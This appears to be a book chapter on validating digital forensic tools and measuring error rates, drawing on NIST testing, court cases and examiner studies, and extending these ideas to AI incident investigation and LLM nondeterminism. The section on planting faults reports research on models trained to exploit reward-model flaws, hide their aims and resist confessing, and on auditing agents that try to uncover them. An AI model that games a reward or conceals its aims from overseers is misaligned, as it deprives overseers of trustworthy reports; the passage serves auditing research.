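In *Williford*, a Texas appeals court accepted a detective's word that EnCase had been tested. By 2004 the court could have asked for better evidence, because NIST had been testing forensic tools since 2002. NIST staff had filled the test disks themselves, so they knew exactly what each tool should find.

Software engineers distinguish validation from verification. Validating a method means showing that it is good enough for the job, while verifying a program means showing that it follows its design correctly, whether or not the design suits the job. Lyle and colleagues give the example of the CRC, an old kind of checksum. It catches accidental copying errors, but a forger can easily change a file without changing its CRC. A program that computes CRCs perfectly would pass verification but still be the wrong choice for detecting tampering. Some papers on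 forensic tools confuse the two, and examiners often use "tool validation" for any test that uses data of known content to show that a tool does what they rely on it to do.

### How NIST tests a tool

NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme had no agreed standard to test against, so its staff write their own specifications. With advice from police, they choose a function, such as copying a disk or searching it for a word. They examine the available tools, list which features all of them offer and which only some do, and write down what each feature should do. They then list the conditions that could affect the result, such as the type of file system, and turn these into test cases. They build the test data, run the tool and compare its output with what they put in the data. Other US government agencies publish the reports, each covering one version of a product.

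The test data needs careful design. To test disk copying, the staff write different content to every sector (a small block, traditionally 512 bytes), including the sector's address, so they can see at once if a tool has put a sector in the wrong place. To test searching, they plant the word "DireWolf" 15 times, once in a live file and once in a deleted file on each of seven file systems, and once in free space. Each is followed by a different number. They also plant "WOLF", "wolf" and "WereWolf" to catch tools that return near matches. Data from real cases would include oddities that nobody thought to plant, but it would also contain personal information, and nobody could be sure what a tool should find in it.

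The programme has tested more than 250 tools, and most had only minor faults. The worst failure, reported in 2003, was in SafeBack 2.0, a disk-copying program. In one configuration it copied only 2,097,270 of a drive's 17,921,835 sectors, about 12 percent, but reported success. The vendor fixed the fault within two days of hearing about it.

When EnCase 4.22a copied a Windows partition, it replaced seven sectors with duplicates and left out an eighth, but Windows stores no user data in any of them. Some search tools missed text in a common 16-bit encoding, especially in languages with accented letters. This fault is more serious in practice, because an examiner who searches for an accented name and gets no results may report that the name isn't on the drive.

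Passing these tests shows only that a tool did not fail under the conditions tested, so it may still have faults. Vendors sometimes fix faults without telling users, and most laboratories don't have the resources to test every tool they own. Laboratories can share general results, but Lyle and colleagues advise retesting after an upgrade. For example, some write blockers use the same hardware as a simple adapter, and if someone installs the adapter's firmware by mistake, the device stops protecting the disk.

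### Casey Anthony's browsing history

In 2011 Florida tried Casey Anthony for the murder of her young daughter. To show that she had planned it, prosecutors relied on a Firefox history file that an examiner had recovered from free space on her computer. According to Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*, the sheriff's office had produced reports from this file with two programs, NetAnalysis in 2008 and CacheBack in 2009. NetAnalysis reported one visit to a page about chloroform, while CacheBack reported 84.

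Craig Wilson, who developed NetAnalysis, obtained the file after the trial and decoded the disputed records by hand, as he describes in Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* (2011). Firefox kept a record for each page and omitted the visit count if there had been only one visit. The record for the chloroform page has no count and gives 15:16:34 as the time of both the first and last visits. Another record shows a visit to MySpace at 15:16:13, with a count of 84. CacheBack gave the chloroform page the time and count of the MySpace visit and did not recover the MySpace record, apparently because it had run the two records together. Wilson was defending his own product, but he published the raw records, and CacheBack's designer later agreed that there had been one visit.

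The examiner had turned to CacheBack because his version of NetAnalysis could not adjust times for daylight saving. At first CacheBack recovered nothing from the file. After its designer, John Bradley, worked on the problem for a few nights, it recovered 8,557 records, 320 fewer than NetAnalysis. The defence noticed that the reports differed and questioned the examiner about it in court. ABA Journal's *Expert* reports that Bradley, who had testified for the prosecution, redesigned the program after he learned of the earlier result. He says he told the prosecutor about the error, but the jurors, who acquitted Anthony, never heard of it.

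Prior testing would probably have caught this fault. The test would need a history file with a frequently visited page next to one visited once. Lyle and colleagues describe almost the same fault in an invented example. But the recovered file was incomplete. Wilson found that 15 of its 9,075 records had lost their web address. If such damage contributed to the fault, a test on intact files could have missed it. Either way, Bradley had altered the program to read this file, so someone should have tested the new version before anyone used its output in a murder trial.

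### The time of a search in the Karen Read case

Prosecutors in Massachusetts accused Karen Read of hitting her boyfriend, the police officer John O'Keefe, with her car in January 2022 and leaving him to die in the snow. Jennifer McCabe, who was with Read when they found him, had searched on her phone for "hos long to die in cold". At Read's first trial, in 2024, the defence expert Richard Green testified that McCabe made the search at 2:27 a.m., hours before they found the body. That timing would have suggested McCabe knew what had happened. The prosecution said she made it at 6:24 a.m. The trial ended without a verdict.

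At the second trial, in 2025, the prosecution called Ian Whiffin of Cellebrite, which makes software for examining phones. Boston 25 News reports that he had recreated the data on test phones and found that 2:27 was when the browser tab had come into focus. He showed the jury that making later searches in the same tab left the recorded time unchanged, according to WHDH. Whiffin agreed that the phone's name for this value, "last viewed time", was misleading, and Cellebrite removed it from its reports in 2023 after his tests. Jessica Hyde, another prosecution expert, also put the search at 6:24, CBS News (2025) reports. Under cross-examination, she accepted that in 2023 she had said the reason for the 2:27 time was unknown, according to Boston 25 News. The second jury acquitted Read of murder.

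Whiffin's experiment shows that McCabe did not necessarily make the search at 2:27, though other evidence is needed to establish that it happened at 6:24. It also shows that verification, which compares the software's output with the stored data, would not have caught the problem, because the time the software extracted really was on the phone. A useful test starts with a known action. The examiner opens a tab, waits, searches in it, and checks which time appears in the report. Whiffin called this "a very simple test", but phones store a great many such values, and an examiner has to suspect one of them before deciding to test it.

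### Missing rows in Danish phone records

Danish phone companies must keep records of which phones communicated, when, and through which mast. A national police office called the Telecenter converts these records into a uniform format for investigators. Lentz and Sunde (2021) explain in *The use of historical call data records as evidence* that the Telecenter's software had a timer, set for example to one hour. When the time was up, the software sent out the converted file without checking whether the conversion had finished. As a result, investigators sometimes received files with missing rows, which might have included a call that supported a suspect's alibi.

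The conversion also shifted some masts' positions on the map, mostly by about 220 metres, which would rarely affect a case. The phone companies' own data contained errors too. Some companies had moved masts without updating their records, and the newspaper *Politiken* found a mast whose registered address and coordinates were more than 100 kilometres apart.

The National Police discovered the fault themselves, according to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data* (2021). They corrected it on 8 March 2019, but the public did not hear of it until June. Prosecutors stopped using phone records as evidence for two months and began to review more than 10,000 cases from 2010 to 2019. Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark* reports that Denmark also released 32 prisoners. By February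 2020 the reviewers had checked 213 of 7,576 convictions. Phone data might have influenced 38 of these, but the reviewers found no relevant errors in them. This is mildly reassuring, though they had checked less than 3 percent of the convictions.

An ordinary test before the software came into use could easily have failed to reveal the missing rows, because a small test file would have finished converting long before the timer ran out. A test with a very large file, or on an overloaded machine, might have revealed the fault, but counting the rows before and after every conversion would have been easier and more dependable. The Telecenter began recommending this to investigators in November 2018, eight years after it started converting the files. No test of the converter could have found the misplaced masts, because finding them required comparing the data with the masts' actual locations.

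Between 2011 and 2019, the Telecenter received data in 100 different formats, with 30 ways of writing a date, and assigned one person to keep the software up to date. Lentz and Sunde point out that each format change required a new check that the software still read the data correctly.

### When two tools agree

Examiners often check one tool's results by running a second tool, a practice known as dual-tool verification. In the Anthony case, two tools gave different results and one of them was wrong. A discrepancy is always a reason to look at the raw data, but it may be harmless. NIST has found search tools whose results differ only because they use different definitions of a match.

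Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence when they may share a fault. In the Read case, Whiffin acknowledged that another company's analysis also gave the earlier time for the search, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2025). If his experiment was right, two companies' products had supported the same wrong conclusion. Suppose two programs each misread one record in 100. If their faults are unrelated, both will misread the same record about once in 10,000. But if the faults arise because both developers misunderstood the same field, the programs will be wrong together once in 100, and running the second won't reveal the error.

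Agreement between tools is therefore good evidence against an error in one developer's code, like CacheBack's, but it does little to show what a record means. To check the meaning, an examiner can repeat the action on a test device or find a record from a separate source, such as the search company's logs.

### Planting a fault in a model

Investigators can use known actions to test a program that reads an AI agent's logs, as Gruber and Hilgert did with OpenClaw. But to test a tool that detects whether a model has a hidden aim, they need a model whose aim they already know. Researchers create one by deliberately training a fault into a model. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

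Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which three of four teams identified a model's concealed aim, was a test of this kind. The researchers had trained the model to please the reward model, a program that scores answers during training, by exploiting its flaws, and not to reveal this aim. Teams could examine features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They could also make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide. The experiment's blind design was a major strength, but it involved only one planted fault, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer.

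*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both limitations by planting many faults and using an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

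The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any were right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Runs with a correct guess |
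|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's messages, with a helper model varying the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the target must continue a reply that a helper model has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
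| Honesty steering: altering the target's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked by prompting the model in unusual ways. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but they did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

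Honesty steering did badly partly because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. An investigator could make the same mistake after a real incident and would have no known correct answer to check the findings against.

The scoring was generous for the purposes of *Daubert*'s testing factor. A run counted as a success if one of ten guesses was right, but a court would give little weight to an expert who offered ten explanations of an incident. The scoring also ignored how many of the other guesses were wrong. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test that did check for wrong findings. The researchers planted flaws in the output of 32 medical prediction models and gave an AI auditor only the predictions. The auditor found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but it also reported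 many problems that a check on the model did not confirm.

A test of an investigative tool should therefore include some models with nothing planted in them, much as NIST plants near matches to catch false hits. Scoring would still be difficult, because ordinary models have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have found some of these.

A test that uses a planted fault also depends on the fault being present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria set in advance. A model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their main Llama models showed the behaviours more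 strongly than the original model, so the problem may lie in the smaller Qwen versions they also released. Even so, confirming a planted behaviour takes a separate experiment, while a NIST tester who plants a word on a disk can confirm that it is there by reading the bytes.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model intensively on one subject, while natural faults arise from training on a huge mixture of material. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this intensive training leaves obvious traces. They gave unrelated text to 33 models trained this way and to their earlier versions, and compared the internal activity on the first few words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to cookery. An AI agent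 with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A tool could therefore find planted faults by detecting recent, narrow training, and still miss a fault that arose naturally.

Later work strengthens this objection. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models. They adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often, but some versions were still much easier to diagnose from their internals than others. Quirks were often harder to find when mixed into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. The 61 models had only about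 a billion weights each, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models people actually use.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, a model called Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three kinds of tool for reading a model's internals, which had all helped to find planted faults, did not improve the predictions. This is a warning sign, but predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden aim. A fair comparison would use the same task for planted and natural faults, which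 is hard to arrange because researchers have no known answer to check against when a hidden aim arises naturally.

One response is to plant faults more realistically. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text into the training removed most of the traces, but sometimes stopped the model from learning the fault properly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate, then blending the resulting weights with those of the original model. It advises against mixing in chat data. It also proposes several measures of realism, which correlate with how hard a fault is to find, but warns that researchers could optimise for the measures instead of for realism.

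If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that fails on planted faults is unlikely to do better on natural ones, so these tests can already rule out bad tools. A good score, however, is only weak support for using a tool on a real incident. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which best resembles a future model.

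### How long a validation lasts

Lyle and colleagues say that a forensic tool needs re-examining whenever the tool or the technology it works on changes. For a phone tool, that could mean every new version of the operating system. Leading AI models change every few months, and a new model may be trained differently. On AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. Given a difference that large, a tool's good result on one model is little reason to trust it on that model's replacement.

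How long a validation lasts therefore depends on the tool. A test of a log reader holds until the log format or the reader changes. A test of a tool for finding hidden aims should lapse with each new model investigated, unless someone repeats the test or shows that the results carry over. If the tool is an AI agent, the laboratory also has to keep running it on the same underlying model it tested, because upgrading the agent invalidates the results just as changing the target does.

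An incident investigator's tool only has to work on the model involved in the incident, and that model will not change if the provider has kept the weights. The provider could make several copies, plant faults like the suspected one in some of them, and give them all to the investigators without saying which are which. This test can be run long after the incident, just as Whiffin ran his phone experiment long after the search in dispute. The parties should agree in advance what counts as a pass, and somebody other than the provider should choose the faults, since the provider may prefer a test that finds nothing. If the provider has deleted the weights, the investigators can test their tools only on a substitute.

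## Error rates

An error rate is the share of cases of a given type in which a method, tool or examiner gives a wrong answer. It is one of the *Daubert* factors, but digital examiners have seldom had a figure to offer. Many argue that a single figure would mislead the court, which is mostly right for software, but the argument is much weaker for the people who interpret the software's results.

### Why courts and reviewers ask for one

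A juror who hears that two fingerprints match needs to know roughly how often examiners declare a match between prints from different people. Examiners used to answer from experience, and some claimed an error rate of zero. The National Academy of Sciences criticised such claims in its 2009 report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It found that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect a sample to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

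In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House, argued that only black-box studies can establish the accuracy of a method that relies on an examiner's judgement. In these studies, researchers give many examiners problems with known solutions and look only at their answers. In an FBI black-box study, fingerprint examiners declared 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600. Because a study of limited size leaves some uncertainty, PCAST wanted juries to hear that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306.

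Neither report gave an error rate for digital forensics. PCAST considered only methods that compare features, such as marks on bullets. The Academy discussed digital evidence briefly and was more concerned about examiners' uneven training and the lack of an agreed certification programme.

### Why a tool has no single figure

In *If Error Rate is Such a Simple Concept* (2010), James Lyle, who worked on NIST's tool tests, rejected calculating a disk-copying tool's error rate by dividing the number of wrongly copied bits by the number of bits copied. His reason was that a tester's drives may not represent the drives that examiners have to copy. For example, the Linux copying program dd left out one sector if a drive had an odd number of sectors, so its measured error rate would depend on how many such drives the tester owned.

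Part of the difficulty is that "error" covers three different things. An algorithm, the procedure a program is meant to follow, can have a random error rate. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so an unrelated file will match a given checksum about once in 65,536 comparisons. For SHA-256, the chance of such a match is practically zero. The program may also carry out the algorithm incorrectly, which is a systematic error because it produces the same wrong result every time certain conditions hold. Finally, the examiner may make a mistake even when the program works correctly.

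One of Lyle's examples shows why averaging systematic errors is futile. A programmer writes a hashing program that works for every file on a Unix computer, then moves it to Windows. The program still works for binary files such as photographs, but it computes the wrong hash for every text file because Windows adds a character to the end of each line.

Suppose an examiner runs this program on two computers with 100,000 files each. A photographer's computer has 1,000 text files, so 1% of the hashes are wrong. A software developer's has 60,000, so 60% are wrong. The average, 30.5%, is not the error rate for either computer. It does not apply to any single file either, because the program always hashes text files incorrectly and photographs correctly. An examiner needs to know which version has the fault and what triggers it. Lyle concluded that testers should describe a tool's failures in this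 way to satisfy the intent of *Daubert*. In a presentation to forensic video analysts, NIST (2018) called a request for a tool's error rate "the wrong question".

Even a carefully measured error rate may become outdated. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* (2018) notes that statistics need a stable population, which computing lacks. On magnetic disks, whether a deleted file could be recovered depended largely on how scattered its pieces were. Solid-state drives store and erase data differently, so the old success rates no longer applied. Rates for separate tasks are also hard to combine. NIST's *Demonstrating Confidence in the Reliability of Digital Forensic Tools* (2021) notes that other disciplines often have a single task, such as matching two samples, whereas one digital examination may involve copying, recovery, searching and interpretation.

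Some digital methods do have random errors, however. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, made this point in comments on the draft of Lyle and colleagues' review, which NIST (2022) published. His examples include software that recognises faces in seized videos or turns speech into searchable text. These tools make statistical errors, and their accuracy can differ between groups of people. Another example is identifying which user of a shared computer owned a deleted file by comparing it with each user's surviving files. According to a presentation hosted by NIST, this method's error rate differs for each drive and each user of that drive. An error rate is worth reporting in such cases if the expert says which material it comes from.

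Wide use does not show that a tested tool has a low error rate. Users can only abandon a tool over errors they notice, and an examiner who never learns the true answer has no reason to notice them. CacheBack's false count of 84 visits to a chloroform page came to light because another program had read the same file. James et al. report that the opposite view seems to be widely accepted, on the grounds that people would stop using a tool with a high error rate.

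### SWGDE's alternative

SWGDE recommends an error mitigation analysis instead of a single error rate. Examiners list what could have gone wrong at each step and what they did about it. They ask whether the technique is valid, whether the tool carries it out correctly in this environment, and whether they have interpreted the results correctly. The safeguards include testing, peer review and checking the result with a second method.

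SWGDE illustrates this with an imaginary tool called Zombie Resurrection, which recovers the names of wiped files. The laboratory wipes 100 files from a test computer and runs the tool, which recovers 75 of the names and reports no false ones. A colleague then gets consistent results on a similar system. The laboratory concludes that the tool is good at finding names but that nobody may claim its list is complete. This is more useful to a court than "25% error" because it shows that the tool's mistakes were all omissions. A name on the list is therefore good evidence that the file existed, but a missing name proves very little.

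However, the guidance has a large gap because it leaves out improper use of tools, misinterpretation and other human error, and instead refers readers to training and good management. In the Karen Read case, the software extracted a real value from the phone and the dispute was over what it meant, so an analysis of the tool alone could have missed the problem.

The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, raised a similar objection to the NIST review. It called the discussion of error rates "a bit of a deflection of the real problem", because nobody knows how often examiners misinterpret data. One of the draft's main findings stated that errors in computer science techniques are negligible, and the Innocence Project asked NIST for evidence of this. The final version of that finding omits the claim but doesn't add the warning about interpretation that the Innocence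 Project wanted. Lyle and colleagues still recommend error mitigation analysis as the correct way to manage uncertainty.

### Do examiners find the same things?

Nina Sunde, a Norwegian police superintendent and researcher, and Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies bias in forensic work, tested examiners directly in 2021. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, from a work computer in an invented case about leaked confidential information. The file contained 11 traces, such as emails, chats and documents, that the researchers had chosen in advance. None was complex, though some took more searching to find.

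Each group of examiners read a different version of the background story. One group read that the suspect had confessed. Another read a weaker hint of guilt, that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute. Others read information that suggested innocence, and a control group read only the basic scenario.

Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 26% of the examiners found four or fewer of the 11 traces, 66% found between five and eight, and 8% found more, but none found all 11. Examiners whose background story was about innocence found the fewest, and those whose story was about the wage dispute found the most. Even examiners with the same story often disagreed with each other. The best groups scored 0.51 and 0.44 on the researchers' measure of consistency, where values below 0.667 are inadequate.

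The evidence of bias is weaker than the evidence of inconsistency. Each of the four groups had only about 13 examiners, and a confession, which ought to be the strongest hint of guilt, made very little difference compared with the control group. This may be because examiners search less hard once a case looks settled, but the experiment wasn't designed to show that. The experiment was also artificial because it left out checks that might happen in practice, such as a colleague reviewing the work or an investigator asking the examiner to look further.

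The results also do not give an error rate for conclusions, because an examiner can miss six traces and still be right about who leaked the documents. But a missed trace could be the one that clears the suspect, so the inconsistency is a serious finding. It fits the NIST reviewers' warning that two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information.

### NIST's black-box study

*Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger test, open to anyone who did digital forensics at work. Trainers at the US Secret Service and the National White Collar Crime Center created two forensic images, one of a phone from an invented murder case and one of a Windows computer from an invented theft of company secrets. Participants downloaded one or both and examined them with whatever tools they liked. Each image came with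 24 multiple-choice questions, and participants could skip any of them.

Seventy-seven people returned answers for the phone and 102 for the computer, and 53 did both. The average score was 19 out of 24 for the phone and 18.5 out of 24 for the computer, and nobody got everything right. Totaled across all questions, the published results show that about 14% of the answers on each test were wrong. Participants skipped another 7% of the phone questions and 9% of the computer questions.

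The 14% figure can't serve as the error rate of digital forensics because it has the same defect as the average for the hashing program. All 77 participants identified the app the phone's owner had used to discuss an illegal deal, but 62% gave the wrong number of Wi-Fi access points the phone had logged. On the computer, everyone identified the version of Windows, but 79% were wrong about how many times a certain program had been "in focus". With more easy questions, the same people would have had a far lower error rate. Guttman and colleagues said they were not trying to establish an error rate for the field.

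Answers to one question also show how hard it is to separate an examiner's error from a tool's. When asked whether the computer held any Korean word-processor documents, 55% of participants answered wrongly. The computer contained a system file that programs use to recognise document types, including Korean ones, and most commercial tools misidentified this file as a Korean document. The fault was in the software, but participants could catch it, since 31 of them answered correctly.

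The participants were volunteers, and NIST could check little about them beyond their email addresses. About four in five of those who registered never sent in answers. If they gave up because the questions were hard, the published scores are too high. But those who finished were doing unpaid work during a pandemic, with no case at stake and perhaps no colleague checking their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual and scored lower. We can't tell which effect was larger. Guttman and colleagues add that the format was artificial and the scenarios were harder than most casework.

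They concluded that examiners can answer difficult questions and that basic operations, such as finding messages and call logs, are probably being done correctly in the field. The Innocence Project objected that the NIST review repeated the reassuring part without mentioning how common wrong answers were. The group miscounted the phone questions as 20, but its complaint is fair. On nine of the 24 questions, more than a quarter of the participants gave a wrong answer or none. The results support confidence in simple searches, but much less in one examiner's solo interpretation of an unusual artefact.

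### Stating certainty in words

Without a rate, an examiner still has to tell the court how sure they are. In *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (2002), the forensic scientist Eoghan Casey proposed a scale for this:

| Level | State of the evidence | Certainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | It contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | It is highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
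| C2 | There is one source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | The sources are harder to tamper with, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | The evidence is protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties such as lost data | Almost certain |
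| C6 | The evidence is tamperproof and unquestionable | Certain |

The scale makes examiners give a reason for their confidence. A finding that a transfer took place would be C2 if the only evidence were an activity log that an AI agent could edit. It could rise to C4 if the bank's separate records showed the same transfer.

But nobody has established how often conclusions at each level turn out to be right, so "probable" (C4) could mean 60% or 95%. The scale is also mostly about tampering and agreement between sources, and an examiner can still misunderstand authentic data. One remedy would be to have examiners state a level for each answer in a proficiency test, then count how often they were right at each level.

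### What a run of faultless tests proves

Suppose a tool or an examiner passes every test. The error rate may still not be zero. If each test has a probability *p* of producing an error, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
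n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n
```

After 300 faultless tests, an error rate of up to about 1% therefore remains possible. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faultless tests. PCAST wanted juries to hear this kind of upper limit for fingerprints, though the figures here apply only when no errors have been observed.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the tool's real uses. The faulty hashing program would process 300 photographs correctly and then fail on the next text file. Running it 300 times on one photograph is even less informative, because that amounts to a single test. In SWGDE's example, recovering 75 names with no false ones would suggest a false-name rate of at most 4%, but only for that operating system and wiping program. Even there, the true rate may be higher, because 75 names from one computer are hardly independent.

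### What could be counted in AI incident work

Much of an AI incident investigation uses ordinary software, such as a program that reads an agent's logs. Lyle's advice applies to this software with little change, so testers should report which entries the program misreads and under what conditions. An error rate would be more useful for the investigator's main conclusion about what caused the incident.

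Measuring an error rate requires a definition of a wrong finding. An investigator makes a wrong finding of cause by naming something that did not contribute to the behaviour, or by ruling out something that did. Suppose the advice firm's investigator blames a false document in the retrieval store, but the assistant recommended the fraudulent product because the provider had updated the model. Anyone who relies on that finding may leave the real cause in place.

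Error-rate tables should list "cause not established" in a separate column. Suppose an investigator takes 100 test cases, gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and reaches no conclusion in 35. The error rate is 5% of all cases but nearly 8% of those with a conclusion. A court that has heard a firm conclusion needs the second figure. It should also hear the number of inconclusive cases, since an investigator can avoid errors by reaching no conclusion in every hard case.

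Investigators will rarely be able to measure error rates from real incidents, because they have no independent record of the true causes. Several causes can produce the same output, and the context or model version that would distinguish them may be gone. The provider might admit to a cause, but it has an interest in which cause is blamed. Two investigators may agree because they made the same mistake. AI incident investigation also has no equivalent of DNA testing, which gave older forensic disciplines an outside check because it could show years later that a conviction was wrong. According to the Innocence Project, nearly 52% of the people whom DNA testing exonerated had been convicted partly on forensic evidence that later proved erroneous.

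The alternative is to create incidents with a known cause. An organiser could set up a copy of the assistant, plant a false document or weaken the checks on its transaction tool, let it run, and save the evidence a real firm would have. The experiments that plant faults in models offer material for some of these cases. Other cases should contain no planted fault, as in tests of forensic tools.

The tests should also be blind, meaning that investigators believe they are working on a real case. People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual, or less carefully, as perhaps happened in NIST's study. Sunde and Dror recommend blind tests with invented cases for digital examiners. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, began adding such cases to its staff's ordinary work, and it later extended the practice to digital evidence. Blind tests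 will be harder to run for AI incidents because there are few investigators, serious incidents tend to be in the news, and a convincing fake would need a company willing to pose as the victim. They are more practical for the small, unpublicised cases that an investigation team might receive every week.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of case, defined by the type of cause and the evidence available. This leaves fewer test incidents for estimating each error rate. Suppose a team investigates 100 test incidents, 20 for each of five kinds of cause, and gets them all right. The upper limit on the error rate is 3% overall, but about 14% for any one kind of cause. The overall figure would apply to real work only if real incidents had the same mixture of causes as the test, and nobody knows the mixture in real incidents.

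More tests are easier to run when the investigator is an AI agent, but repeated runs on one incident show only how consistent the agent is on that incident. The organiser needs new cases to learn how well it does on other incidents. AuditBench's many runs, for example, covered only 14 planted behaviours.

An expert could then tell a court, for example, that their team never named the wrong cause in 60 blind cases where someone had planted a false document and the full logs survived. The expert could add that the team's error rate in such cases is probably below 5%, but should admit that planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones. If the logs are missing in the case before the court, that figure doesn't apply, and the expert should say that no error rate is known.

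## Repeating an examination when the system's output varies

Digital examiners can manage without a single error rate partly because an opponent can check each result. An examiner who reports a deleted email hands over the forensic image, and the other side's expert can look for the email in the same place. Britain's ACPO principles require that an independent third party be able to follow the examiner's steps and get the same result.

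A result is repeatable if the same examiner gets it again by repeating the procedure on the same material, and reproducible if a different examiner or laboratory also gets it. A forensic image allows both kinds of check because reading it doesn't alter it. Examiners may still disagree, as the 53 in Sunde and Dror's study did over one evidence file, but they know they had the same evidence, so the difference must come from their tools or their judgement.

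An investigator who replays an AI incident can't draw that conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that even faithfully preserved AI evidence may not reproduce the behaviour. If one expert runs the advice firm's assistant on the recorded inputs and it requests the unauthorised transfer, and another expert runs it and it doesn't, both may have done everything right.

### Why a language model may not repeat itself

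Much of the variation is deliberate, because software picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities come from a score for every possible token, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much the scores matter. If *z_i* is the score of token *i*, its probability is:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
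```

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example with four tokens in *The Token Not Taken*. The highest-scoring token has an 87% chance of being selected at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always selects the highest-scoring token.

Random selection alone would not prevent an exact replay, because the "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same picks if everything else is equal. But few operators of commercial models offer that much control. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two services. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero, and four more accepted it but ignored it, according to the provider's documentation.

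The next cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer kept only three significant figures. If it added 4 to 1,000, it would round 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more figures, but a language model adds up thousands of products for each score, so the order can still affect the result.

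The order of those additions depends on how busy the service is. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, which can slightly change a request's scores. The effect is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one ranks first. The chosen token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

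Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how such a difference spreads. They sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then resent them under a realistic load and compared the 512-token answers. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched throughout. After the first difference, though, most pairs had almost nothing in common.

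Nobody can easily predict when a system's output will vary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt through a model at a temperature of zero, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave a different answer, starting at the 58th token. In a stricter rerun, the model always gave the same answer, but a related model gave two different answers.

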